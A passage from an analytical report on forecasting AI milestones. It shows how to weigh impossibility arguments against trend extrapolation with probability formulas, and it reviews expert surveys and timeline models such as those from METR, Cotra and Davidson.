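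| Outcome by mid-2025 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did worse. Superforecasters tend to start from base rates and distrust dramatic change, which works well on most political questions. The four results count less against the forecasters than four independent failures would, because the rapid improvement of language models after 2022 drove all four. The results also concern benchmarks, where trends have been strongest, so the tournament doesn't show that the same people were too cautious about jobs or scientific discoveries.

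In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance that it would be above about 40. The model with the 12-hour estimate then solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it.

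METR's November estimate of 27 hours was very close to Cotra's January median. Growth at the reported rate would add about eight hours by the end of the year, which would still be within her original range. On METR's scale, her January forecast was therefore much better than the revised one. The comparison is imperfect because the November tasks were new and harder, and a model might have scored far more than 27 hours on tasks like the old ones. But the February estimate that prompted the revision had a very wide confidence interval and was within her original range, so it shouldn't have moved her forecast fourfold.

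Forecasters who expected very fast progress have also been surprised. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI within a few years. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculated that this put real progress five months ahead of the scenario. Although their own group had written the scenario, they called this "very unexpected" because they had since moved their forecasts to later dates.

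Eleven days later Naam compared the same scenario with internal data from OpenAI and Google, and found that the scenario's time horizons were more than 110 times too long. Both comparisons can be right, because the pace of research at one company and the length of messy task that an AI can finish unaided are different quantities. An AI can speed up its developers a great deal while they still check its work every few minutes. A forecaster therefore has to decide which of the two quantities a milestone resembles before including a trend forecast in a combined probability. For a score on checkable tasks, the record supports extrapolating recent growth with a range at least as wide as Cotra's in January. For unsupervised work in an ordinary job, it supports a later date and a wider range, because the measurements are newer and the gap between tests and practice has no settled trend.

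## Combining an impossibility argument with a trend in one probability

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend may conclude that AI has a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2036, and then read an argument that no machine can ever reach it. The forecaster can use probability theory to combine the two without first deciding which is right. This takes a credence that the argument is sound and a separate forecast for the case in which it isn't. Choosing these inputs is harder than the arithmetic. Inputs about AI in the worked examples are illustrative unless a source is named.

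### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out the method for scientific reports that give a catastrophe a very low probability. Let X be the event and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. X can happen in two ways that exclude each other, with A true or with A false, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing P(X|A) for the probability of X given A, the equation becomes

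P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A report that puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, because its writers can't allow for mistakes they haven't noticed. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The second term of the formula then adds one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure.

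The chance of a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. An analysis of medical papers, cited by Ord and colleagues, estimated that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many other papers have flaws that are not serious enough for retraction.

"Probing the Improbable" divides soundness into three conditions: the background theory is adequate, the model applies it adequately to the case, and the calculations are correct. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. Impossibility arguments about AI are most exposed to this kind of error, because a bridge premise is a claim that a model fits the case.

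### The Large Hadron Collider

In 2008 physicists at CERN were preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider, and critics feared that it might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate immediately. If it didn't, it would probably be unable to shed its electric charge, in which case the danger from similar black holes made by cosmic rays should already be evident. If both of those arguments were wrong, either the black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

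Their paper gave no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano put it at less than 10^-40 at an Oxford conference. A number that small can only be the risk assuming the physics is right.

Ord and colleagues asked how low the second half of the formula had to be for the risk to be acceptable, without claiming that a disaster was likely. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument for it.

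Their example of such a flaw came from an earlier collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, where a safety argument had put one risk below two in a billion a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error somewhere, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so the flaw made the argument unreliable but did not mean the collider was dangerous.

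### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, makes the same point with an election. Suppose a statistical model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. This figure is the confidence inside the model. Someone who knows nothing else about the election should be much less confident, because programmers write faulty code and staff publish results under the wrong candidate's name far more often than once in a billion times.

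Doubt about a model should pull the observer's estimate back toward 50%, even if a faulty model could just as easily be too low as too high. Without the model, the observer would have started near 50%, and a fault in the model removes the reason for moving away from there. For the same reason, an argument that deserves 99% trust can lower a probability at most about a hundredfold, even if the probability it gives is 10^-20.

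Not every tiny probability needs this correction. A ticket in a fair lottery with a billion players has a one in a billion chance, and learning that the lottery may be rigged doesn't raise any particular player's chance unless there is a reason to think it is rigged in that player's favour. Ord and colleagues respond similarly to the worry that their method would forbid somebody to drop a pencil in case that destroys the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

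*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* also quotes a creationist who calculated odds of 10^4,478,296 to one that God made the first cell. The arithmetic may well be correct, but it describes proteins coming together purely by chance, which is not how biologists think life began. The creationist's mistake was to treat the result of a calculation that didn't fit the case as the probability of the conclusion.

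An impossibility argument has an inside confidence of 100%, because the milestone cannot be reached if the argument is sound and covers it. The forecaster's outside confidence therefore depends entirely on how likely the argument is to be sound and to cover the milestone.

### Applying the formula to an AI milestone

Let A now mean that the argument is sound and rules the milestone out. P(X|A) is then zero, and the first half of the formula disappears. If c is the forecaster's credence in A, then

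P(X) = P(X|not A) × (1 − c).

The table uses this formula with two different trend forecasts.

| Credence in the argument | Forecast if the trend implies 60% | Forecast if the trend implies 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% |
| 10% | 54% | 18% |
| 30% | 42% | 14% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 92% | 4.8% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

A forecaster who starts from 60% needs a credence c of about 92% in the impossibility argument to bring the milestone's probability below 5%, since 1 − c has to be less than 5/60. If the same forecaster thinks the argument is as likely to be right as wrong, they should still put the milestone at 30%, so they can take the argument seriously and still think the milestone has a substantial chance.

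The 60% has to be the forecast assuming the argument fails, but a published forecast may already include a discount for the argument. If another forecaster reached 60% after allowing a 10% chance that the argument is right, the figure to use is 0.60/0.90, or about 67%. Discounting the 60% again would count the same doubt twice. *in defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on how to treat other people's opinions, warns of similar double counting and recommends keeping "credence by my lights" separate from credence "all things considered". Forecasts are easier to combine when forecasters publish both figures.

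The argument's conclusion can still be true even if the argument is flawed. A milestone might be out of reach for a reason nobody has thought of, and the forecaster has to allow for this in the 60% as well.

### Building the credence from three parts

A forecaster can estimate c by assigning a probability to each part of the argument and multiplying them. Suppose the formal core has a 99% chance of being correct. If it is correct, the bridge premise has a 10% chance of being true. If both hold, the argument has a 50% chance of covering the milestone. Then c is 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.50, or about 5%, and a 60% trend forecast falls to 57%.

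The next table shows what would happen if the forecaster became certain of one part and left the others alone.

| Part the forecaster becomes certain of | Credence in the argument | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 57% |
| Formal core | 5.0% | 57% |
| Scope | 9.9% | 54% |
| Bridge premise | 49.5% | 30% |

Checking the proof again would barely change the forecast here, while settling the bridge premise could halve it. The probabilities are multiplied together, and a part at 10% can increase tenfold while a part at 99% can hardly increase. Objections like Rapaport's to Landgrebe and Smith therefore matter more to a forecast than another check of the proof.

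If the core has a 99% probability of being correct, the bridge premise and the scope would each need about 96% for the combined probability to reach 92%. A defender who wants to bring a forecast below 5% therefore has to show that both are almost certain.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can make the final estimate too low. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six hurdles with roughly even odds at each. *The multiple stage fallacy* argues that people who do this tend not to update enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. If Trump had already won the early contests, he would have been a much stronger candidate than he was in August 2015.

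The same mistake would give an impossibility argument too little weight. If human behaviour were impossible to learn from data, many ordinary jobs would look harder to automate than they do now. The probability for scope has to assume that human behaviour can't be learned from data, and a forecaster who does this properly might raise it from 50% to 80%. The credence then rises from 5% to 8%, and the forecast falls to 55%. The correction is small here but could be enormous over ten stages.

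The product also isn't the probability that the milestone can never be reached. The historical starting credence of about 10% covers every possible barrier, including those no argument has identified.

### Updating on new results

Credence in an argument should fall when a result is more likely if the argument is wrong than if it is right. Suppose a forecaster gives an impossibility argument 30%, and an AI system is about to take a new test. The forecaster expects it to pass with 20% probability if the argument holds and 80% if it doesn't. If the system passes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on the argument, 3 to 7, by the likelihood ratio of 1/4. This gives odds of 3 to 28, or a credence of about 10%. If the trend forecast gives the milestone a 60% chance when the argument is wrong, the overall chance of the milestone rises from 42% to 54%.

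If the system fails, the likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 in the argument's favour, so credence in the argument rises to 63% and the forecast falls to 22%.

Before the test, the system has a 62% chance of passing, which would lower the credence by about 20 points, and a 38% chance of failing, which would raise it by about 33, so the average change is zero. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this principle to people who grow more worried about AI each time a better model appears. If they could see that coming, they should have been more worried already. Likewise, a sceptic who expects to be impressed by next year's models should update now. A forecaster can consistently think a small change in one direction is likely only if a less likely but larger change in the other direction balances it.

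Some impossibility arguments have no bearing on whether a system passes a test. If the system is as likely to pass when the argument is right as when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a pass does not change the forecaster's credence in the argument. But the argument cannot lower forecasts of similar results either, because the probability of passing is the same at any credence in it. Searle's argument about understanding is an example, and this holds for every test of performance.

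A defender can also reinterpret an argument after a surprising result so that the result no longer counts against it. A forecaster may still give the bridge premise 10%, but the argument now covers less. If the chance that it covers the milestone drops from 50% to 10%, the credence that the premise is true and the argument covers the milestone drops from 5% to 1%, so the argument should affect the forecast much less.

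Forecasters can at least update on Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about fresh tests. They cite SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark that uses privately held code to limit contamination. Leading models scored roughly 23% on it when it appeared, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. As Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, the new tasks were also deliberately longer and harder, which weakens this evidence. If a gap that large had a 90% chance of appearing if their argument is right and a 70% chance if it is wrong, a 30% credence in the argument would rise only to about 36%. Forecasters would learn more from how quickly the gap closes on tests of equal difficulty whose questions keep changing.

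Forecasters can easily exaggerate the effect of several results in a row by treating them as independent. Five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 4, would reduce a 30% credence in the impossibility argument to about 0.04%. But five mathematical discoveries by closely related models aren't independent. Once one such model has solved a famous problem, another success is much less surprising even to someone who accepts the argument, so it should reduce the credence far less.

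### Discounting the trend as well

The formula so far treats the impossibility argument as uncertain and accepts the trend forecast as it stands. Trends fail too, more often because of practical limits than limits in principle. A forecaster can include this by giving a probability to each of three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Credence | Chance of the milestone | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit in principle rules the milestone out | 5% | 0% | 0% |
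| A practical limit slows progress sharply | 35% | 10% | 3.5% |
| The trend continues | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Total | 100% | | 51.5% |

If there is a practical limit, the milestone still has a 10% chance because developers might reach it before hitting the limit or find a way around the limit. If the trend continues, the milestone has only an 80% chance because the measured trend may be a poor predictor of performance on the work the milestone requires.

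The forecast is 28.5 points below the 80% it would be if nothing could interfere with the trend. The limit in principle accounts for 4 of those points and the practical limit for the other 24.5. Raising the credence in the limit in principle from 5% to 20%, and scaling the other two credences down in proportion, lowers the forecast by about eight points, to about 43%. Keeping the original credences but lowering the chance of the milestone if the trend continues from 80% to 60% has a larger effect, bringing the forecast to 39.5%.

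Practical limits deserve more of a forecaster's time for this reason, even though philosophers have written less about them. Lijo argues for a combination of four obstacles:

- the energy and computation that AGI would need
- the long development and shared culture behind human abilities
- the difficulty of transferring causal, embodied knowledge to new situations
- the lack of any clear specification of what it would mean to exceed human intelligence in general

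Lijo claims that none of these is fatal alone, but that easing one makes at least one other worse. For example, more computation might compensate for slow learning, but it would take more energy. Lijo concludes that current methods won't produce AGI in less than ten years, not that AGI is impossible in principle, so most of the argument belongs in the second row of the table. Lijo also states what would refute the hypothesis, including thresholds for how efficiently a system learns from examples and how well it transfers skills without retraining. These conditions let a forecaster update on the hypothesis instead of arguing about who has the burden of proof.

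A new result can change all three credences. Suppose a system passes a test that it had a 20% chance of passing if there is a limit in principle, 40% if there is a practical limit and 80% if the trend continues. Multiplying each credence by the matching chance of passing, then rescaling so that the credences sum to 100%, gives about 2%, 22% and 76%. The forecast rises from 51.5% to 63%, mostly because the practical limit has become less likely.

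### Arguments that share a premise

Suppose a forecaster gives each of three impossibility arguments a 5% chance of ruling out the milestone, based on a 10% chance that its bridge premise is true and a 50% chance that its scope covers the milestone. If the arguments are independent, the chance that at least one rules out the milestone is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. If all three depend on the same bridge premise and only their scopes are independent, the chance is just under 9%, and adding more arguments that depend on that premise can never raise it above 10%.

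The best-known arguments overlap in this way. Landgrebe and Smith, van Rooij and colleagues, and Roli and colleagues start from different mathematics and biology, but each needs some version of the claim that human abilities are too varied or open-ended for a program to acquire. Anyone who doubts that claim has reason to doubt all three arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent arguments would be.

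Giddings and Mangano's safety case shows how separate arguments can strengthen a conclusion. Each argument was meant to hold even if the previous one failed, and the last relied on observations of stars instead of a theory of black holes. Ord and colleagues thought the combination was much stronger than any one part, though they still wanted further checks. The nearest equivalent for AI would combine an argument about learning with, for example, one about energy supply. The two could fail for different reasons, although the energy argument would concern a practical limit.

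Evidence for the trend also overlaps. Rising scores on ten benchmarks may all reflect the same growth in computing power. A forecaster who counts them as ten independent reasons for optimism makes the same mistake as a sceptic who counts overlapping impossibility arguments separately.

### When the true hypothesis is missing

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to calculate that it was between 20 and 40 million years old. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. He allowed for uncertain measurements but not for radioactivity, a heat source nobody knew about. However carefully he weighed the hypotheses he had, he would not have reached the right answer.

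A forecaster can reserve some probability for an unknown hypothesis. Suppose the three hypotheses in the table share 90% and "something else" gets 10%. The forecast is then 46% if the milestone is impossible under the unknown hypothesis and 56% if it is certain, so the reserve changes the forecast by about five points at most.

The table omits some events that are easier to foresee than radioactivity was, such as governments or companies choosing to stop, or a war that destroys chip factories. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the chance of avoiding five such derailments. They give a 70% chance of avoiding a delay from regulation, 90% for delays caused by AI itself, 70% for war, 90% for pandemics and 95% for severe depressions. Together, these give a 38% chance of avoiding all five. They argue that progress towards AGI would itself make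 regulation and war more likely, because governments would fear for jobs and for their own power. A forecaster who finds these estimates too pessimistic still needs to decide whether the 80% in the third row already allows for such events.

### Zero, one and unproved mathematics

A credence of exactly 1 in an impossibility argument can never fall, because the odds against the argument are zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. If a machine then reached the milestone the argument rules out, Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. A forecaster who starts at 99.9% can still learn from evidence. Five independent results, each four times as likely if the argument is wrong as if it is right, would lower that credence to about 49%.

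Even a checked theorem could be wrong, since mathematicians have sometimes accepted proofs that later turned out to have errors. But the difference between 99.99% and 100% confidence in a checked theorem is too small to affect an AI forecast.

Assigning a probability to an unproved mathematical statement is harder. The statement is true or false whatever happens in the world, so under the usual axioms of probability its probability is 1 or 0. But people don't know all the consequences of what they believe, and they can still give sensible probabilities in between. For example, a randomly chosen 100-digit number has about a one in 230 chance of being prime, and that is a sensible probability for someone who hasn't tested the number. We can check such judgements against how often they turn out to be right. If a mathematician gives 90% to each of many conjectures, about nine in ten should turn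 out to be true.

The Ingenia theorem needs this treatment because it assumes unproved claims about computational hardness. If P equalled NP, the learning problem would not be intractable, so a forecaster can't consistently give the theorem's conclusion a higher probability than the claim that P and NP differ. In William Gasarch's polls of researchers, the share who thought P and NP differ rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, according to *Guess Which Way?* (2024). Among experts, the share in 2019 was 99%.

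The poll figures are shares of people, not probabilities. If 100 researchers were each 88% sure, all of them would give the same answer and the poll would show 100%. But even a forecaster who used 88% as the probability of the formal core would have a credence of 4.4% in the argument instead of 5%, so the bridge premise affects the result far more than P versus NP does.

### Whether any claim deserves a "nontrivial probability"

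Allowing for model uncertainty can become a way to avoid argument. Chappell's *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) uses Ord and colleagues' reasoning to defend longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority. He argues that even if a reassuring model deserves 99% credence, we can't conclude that little is at stake, because a 1% chance of enormous stakes can dominate the expected value.

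The philosopher David Thorstad objects to arguments of this form in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He has in mind claims such as the "time of perils" hypothesis, which says that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low for a very long time. He thinks such claims start out implausible and lack good evidence, and that their defenders often respond by assigning them a "nontrivial" probability instead of supplying the evidence.

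He objects, first, that anyone can invent rival claims with equally high stakes, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols for ever, so we need arguments to justify giving one claim a higher probability than another. Second, he argues that most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because they contradict one another and can't all be true. Third, repeating the move quickly shrinks the combined probability, since three independent assumptions at 1% each have only a one-in-a-million chance of all being true.

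Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He had used the 1% figure to illustrate how expected value works, and he accepts that people may give a claim an extremely low probability when they think that is warranted. He added that nobody's starting beliefs are correct by default, so Thorstad can't assume that the burden of proof always falls on the other side. A commenter, David Mathers, thought the carols were a poor comparison, partly because they are far more specific and because people want to avoid extinction and will work to prevent it.

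Thorstad is right that a nonzero probability needn't be as high as 1%, and this applies to both sides of the dispute about AI. The fact that nobody has ruled out a claim doesn't justify giving it a 5% chance, whether it is a sceptic's claim that AGI is impossible or an enthusiast's claim that AGI will arrive by next summer. Either figure needs support, such as a plausible mechanism, partial success or a record of similar claims.

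For most AI milestones, however, the objection has little effect on the forecast. If the trend implies a 60% probability, reducing the credence in an impossibility argument from 1% to one in a million raises the forecast from 59.4% to about 60%. The objection matters much more when that credence is near 100%, where raising it from 99% to 99.9% cuts the forecast from 0.6% to 0.06%.

### The case for near-certainty

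Some sceptics think forecasts near zero are justified without proof of impossibility. *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* puts the chance well below 0.1%, lower than the chance of the Green candidate Jill Stein winning the US presidency in 2028. Its demanding definition of AGI requires a system to at least match people in reliability, creativity, adapting to novel problems and learning from few examples. It argues that benchmarks favour tasks that software can mark, that AI had so far done little for productivity, and that any new design was very unlikely to go from conception to AGI in seven years.

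*Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* argues that AI may need more than 2,500 times as much data or experience as a person to learn the same skill, and that scaling cannot physically make up the difference. This is a serious objection to a forecast that relies on scale alone, but it is weaker if learning becomes more efficient. A threefold improvement in efficiency every year would close a 2,500-fold gap in about seven years. Algorithms have improved at about that rate in their use of computation, but that doesn't show that their use of examples will improve as quickly.

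Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also reach a low number, though they accept that AGI is possible and think it likely to arrive eventually. They estimate a 0.4% chance that AI will do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They get this figure by multiplying ten conditional probabilities, including 60% for inventing the algorithms, 40% for finding a way to learn faster than humans, and 16% for making the computation cheap enough. They admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argue that their steps are generic enough to cover alternative routes and that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded.

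That defence answers the usual criticism, but the result is still sensitive to the ten factors. Their geometric average is about 58%. If it were 79%, the product would be 10%, or 25 times as high. The result also depends on the milestone. The estimate includes a 60% chance of cheap, capable robots, which a milestone limited to desk work wouldn't need.

Suppose a reader has 90% confidence in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' framework, which gives the milestone a 0.4% chance, and would otherwise give it a 30% chance. The combined forecast is 0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.4%. The 10% doubt about the framework contributes more than eight times as much to this forecast as the framework's own estimate.

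*AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* has a similar difficulty because it gives both a probability below 0.1% and a confidence of "upwards of 95%" in that judgement. If the confidence is 95%, then even if AGI had no chance when the judgement is right, its chance when the judgement is wrong would have to be below 2% for the total to stay under 0.1%. A sceptic has little reason to be so sure that AGI would not arrive by 2032 if the judgement is wrong.

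A commenter on the post argues for wider margins because somebody in 2018 would have thought it extremely unlikely that an obscure research idea would attract hundreds of billions of dollars and solve unseen Olympiad problems within seven years. The example is selective, since most obscure ideas fail, but it weakens the claim that seven years is obviously too short. The post also relied on the failure of AI agents, but progress in 2026 has made that evidence outdated.

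A forecast below 0.1% can still be reasonable. A general worry about overconfidence is not evidence about AI, and someone who has studied a question closely may be justified in giving a probability that would be reckless from a newcomer. Many minor-party candidates have run for president and none like Stein has come close to winning, but there is no comparable record for AGI. Near-certainty is easier to defend for a short period or a very demanding milestone. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give less than 0.1% to a machine that equals people in every respect by next month and 40% to one that does most paid desk work by 2036.

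## The weight given in surveys and forecasting models, and what planners should do with it

Few AI researchers seem to think that human-level AI is impossible, but surveys seldom ask them for the probability that it is. Most ask when it will arrive, and some offer "never" as an answer. Forecasting models mostly leave impossibility out. Planners therefore have to estimate the probability themselves, though a rough estimate is enough for many decisions.

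### Surveys that offer "never" as an answer

In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary. The organisers asked participants when machines would first simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years".

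According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser has pointed out that many of the voters were probably students and that some may have thought the question was partly about consciousness. Answers to other questions that day suggest that the wording mattered a lot. The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought. 21% answered "never" when the question was about the brain's basic operations, and 14% when it was about its architecture.

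Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013. They described a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then asked in which year the probability of such a machine would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year.

| Probability in the question | Ticked "never" | What the tick implies about the machine |
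|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 people (1.2%) | Less than a 10% chance that it ever exists |
| 50% | 7 people (4.1%) | Less than a 50% chance |
| 90% | 28 people (16.5%) | Less than a 90% chance |

About five in six respondents therefore thought the machine at least 90% likely to exist eventually. The sample probably leaned towards optimists, because 65% of the people invited from AGI conferences replied, compared with 10% from a Greek association of AI researchers. Some answers are also hard to reconcile. Only two people gave the machine less than a 10% chance, yet 17.8% ticked "no method will ever contribute to this aim" when asked which research approaches might contribute most to it.

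The survey's best-known dates, including Müller and Bostrom's median of 2075 for the 90% mark, leave out the "never" answers. If those 28 answers are counted as later than any date, the median becomes the year by which about 60% of the dated answers fall, which is later than 2075.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

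The other 20% has to cover practical limits, wars, systems that cost too much and a panel that can't agree, as well as impossibility. So the median expert presumably gives impossibility a probability well below 20%, which is compatible with a starting credence of about 10%.

Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives before 2100 gives roughly 20% and 40% overall. Certainty that AGI would arrive this century would raise the experts' 2039 figure only from 20% to 25%, so their doubts about timing matter far more than any belief in impossibility. Their timelines may also be too cautious. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a measurement of 3 hours 6 minutes before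 the survey had closed.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used a better question format, though on a different subject. Respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience will never exist. The median answer was 10% among AI researchers and 25% among the US public. Like Searle's argument, these answers have no bearing on performance milestones, but a survey about capabilities could use the same wording to get the credence that forecasters need.

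### What 76% of AAAI's respondents doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a report by 24 researchers, together with a survey of 475 people. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The question was about one method, with no date attached, and not about whether AGI is possible. The answer therefore corresponds to "no system of the current design", the conclusion that limits a ten-year forecast least.

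Other survey answers show that many respondents had another route in mind. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that symbolic techniques, which use explicit logic and rules, would make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. Someone with that view can expect scaling to fail and a hybrid system to succeed. The report's chapter on robots and other embodied AI found "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to agents that match people.

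Stuart Russell, one of the 24 researchers, said in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* that the basic problem is the use of large feedforward circuits. He thinks these circuits must be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately, so they need vast amounts of data and still leave gaps. His example was that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs. Russell's objection applies to a type of design, as do the theorems about transformers that answer without intermediate steps. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists other weaknesses the panel identified, including long-term planning, continual learning and episodic memory, all of which are open research problems.

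A respondent could doubt scaling and still expect AGI fairly soon. Suppose someone gives scaling alone a 20% chance of producing AGI within ten years, and thinks that if it fails, a new approach has a 50% chance in the same period. Their overall forecast is 20% + 80% × 50%, or 60%.

The 76% figure also may not represent all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% chose embodied AI, for example. The panel finished its work in spring 2025, and "current approaches" have changed a good deal since then.

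### Impossibility in forecasting models

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. It compared the task with biological quantities, such as the computation a brain performs during childhood or the computation evolution performed to produce brains, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. Cotra gave six such hypotheses a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the chance that none of them was right. That 10% combines impossibility with other ways the approach could fail.

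The 10% reserve didn't correct the model's most damaging error, which was in one of its inputs. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Halving it every two and a half years improves efficiency 16-fold in a decade, while the threefold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate improves it about 59,000-fold. The slow estimate of algorithmic progress had already made the forecast too late, and the reserve made it later. In 2022, Cotra moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040.

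Tom Davidson's 2021 semi-informative priors model explicitly includes the possibility that AGI is impossible, with a starting weight of 10% in the central case. The model leaves out the details of current AI and treats the effort to build AGI since 1956 as a series of trials with an unknown chance of success, using a generalised form of Laplace's rule.

A simplified version of the model shows how decades without AGI affect the weight on impossibility. In this version, if AGI is possible, the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300. The rule then gives 70 years of failure a probability of 299/369, or 81%. If AGI is impossible, 70 years of failure are certain. Bayes' rule raises the weight on impossibility from 10% to only about 12%, because 70 years of failure were likely even if AGI is possible. The full model also treats growth in research and computing power as extra trials, and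 gives AGI about an 8% chance by 2036. Davidson offered this as a starting point that forecasters should adjust for the evidence it leaves out, and did not estimate the chance that the whole framework is wrong.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, simulates the automation of AI research in much more detail. It has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). One of them determines whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, and changing it can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The automation curve levels off at 105% by default, so a sufficiently capable AI always automates all coding, and the model doesn't allow for a permanent limit. Eli Lifland, one of its developers, moved a personal median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to account for unknown mistakes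 and for data bottlenecks that the model leaves out.

METR's alternative has only eight parameters. Let E be effective compute, H the level of it at which AI can do half of AI research and development, and f the share that AI can do. Then

f/(1 − f) = (E/H)^v,

where v is the speed at which extra capability turns into automation. METR assumes that 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. To go from 50% automation to 99%, the left side has to rise from 1 to 99, so effective compute has to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). That is about a thousandfold at the low end of the range and 240 millionfold at the high end. The model starts with effective compute growing about 13-fold a year, and its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

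In this equation f never reaches 100%, but with enough compute it can exceed any lower level. A forecaster could represent an impossibility argument by capping f. If AI could never do more than 90% of the work, automation would never reach 99%, and people could get at most a tenfold speed-up by concentrating on the remaining tenth.

METR includes no such ceiling. It concludes that every sensible model will put the arrival of superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or people slow it on purpose. The wall it describes is a practical limit: growth in computing and staff slows around 2030, and developers find no new designs or other useful ways to spend money. METR does not estimate the probability of this, and it thinks testing the model on past data is probably not feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025. Forecasters who use its dates should treat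 them as assuming no wall, and make their own allowances for practical limits and for limits in principle.

### When preparation is worth the cost

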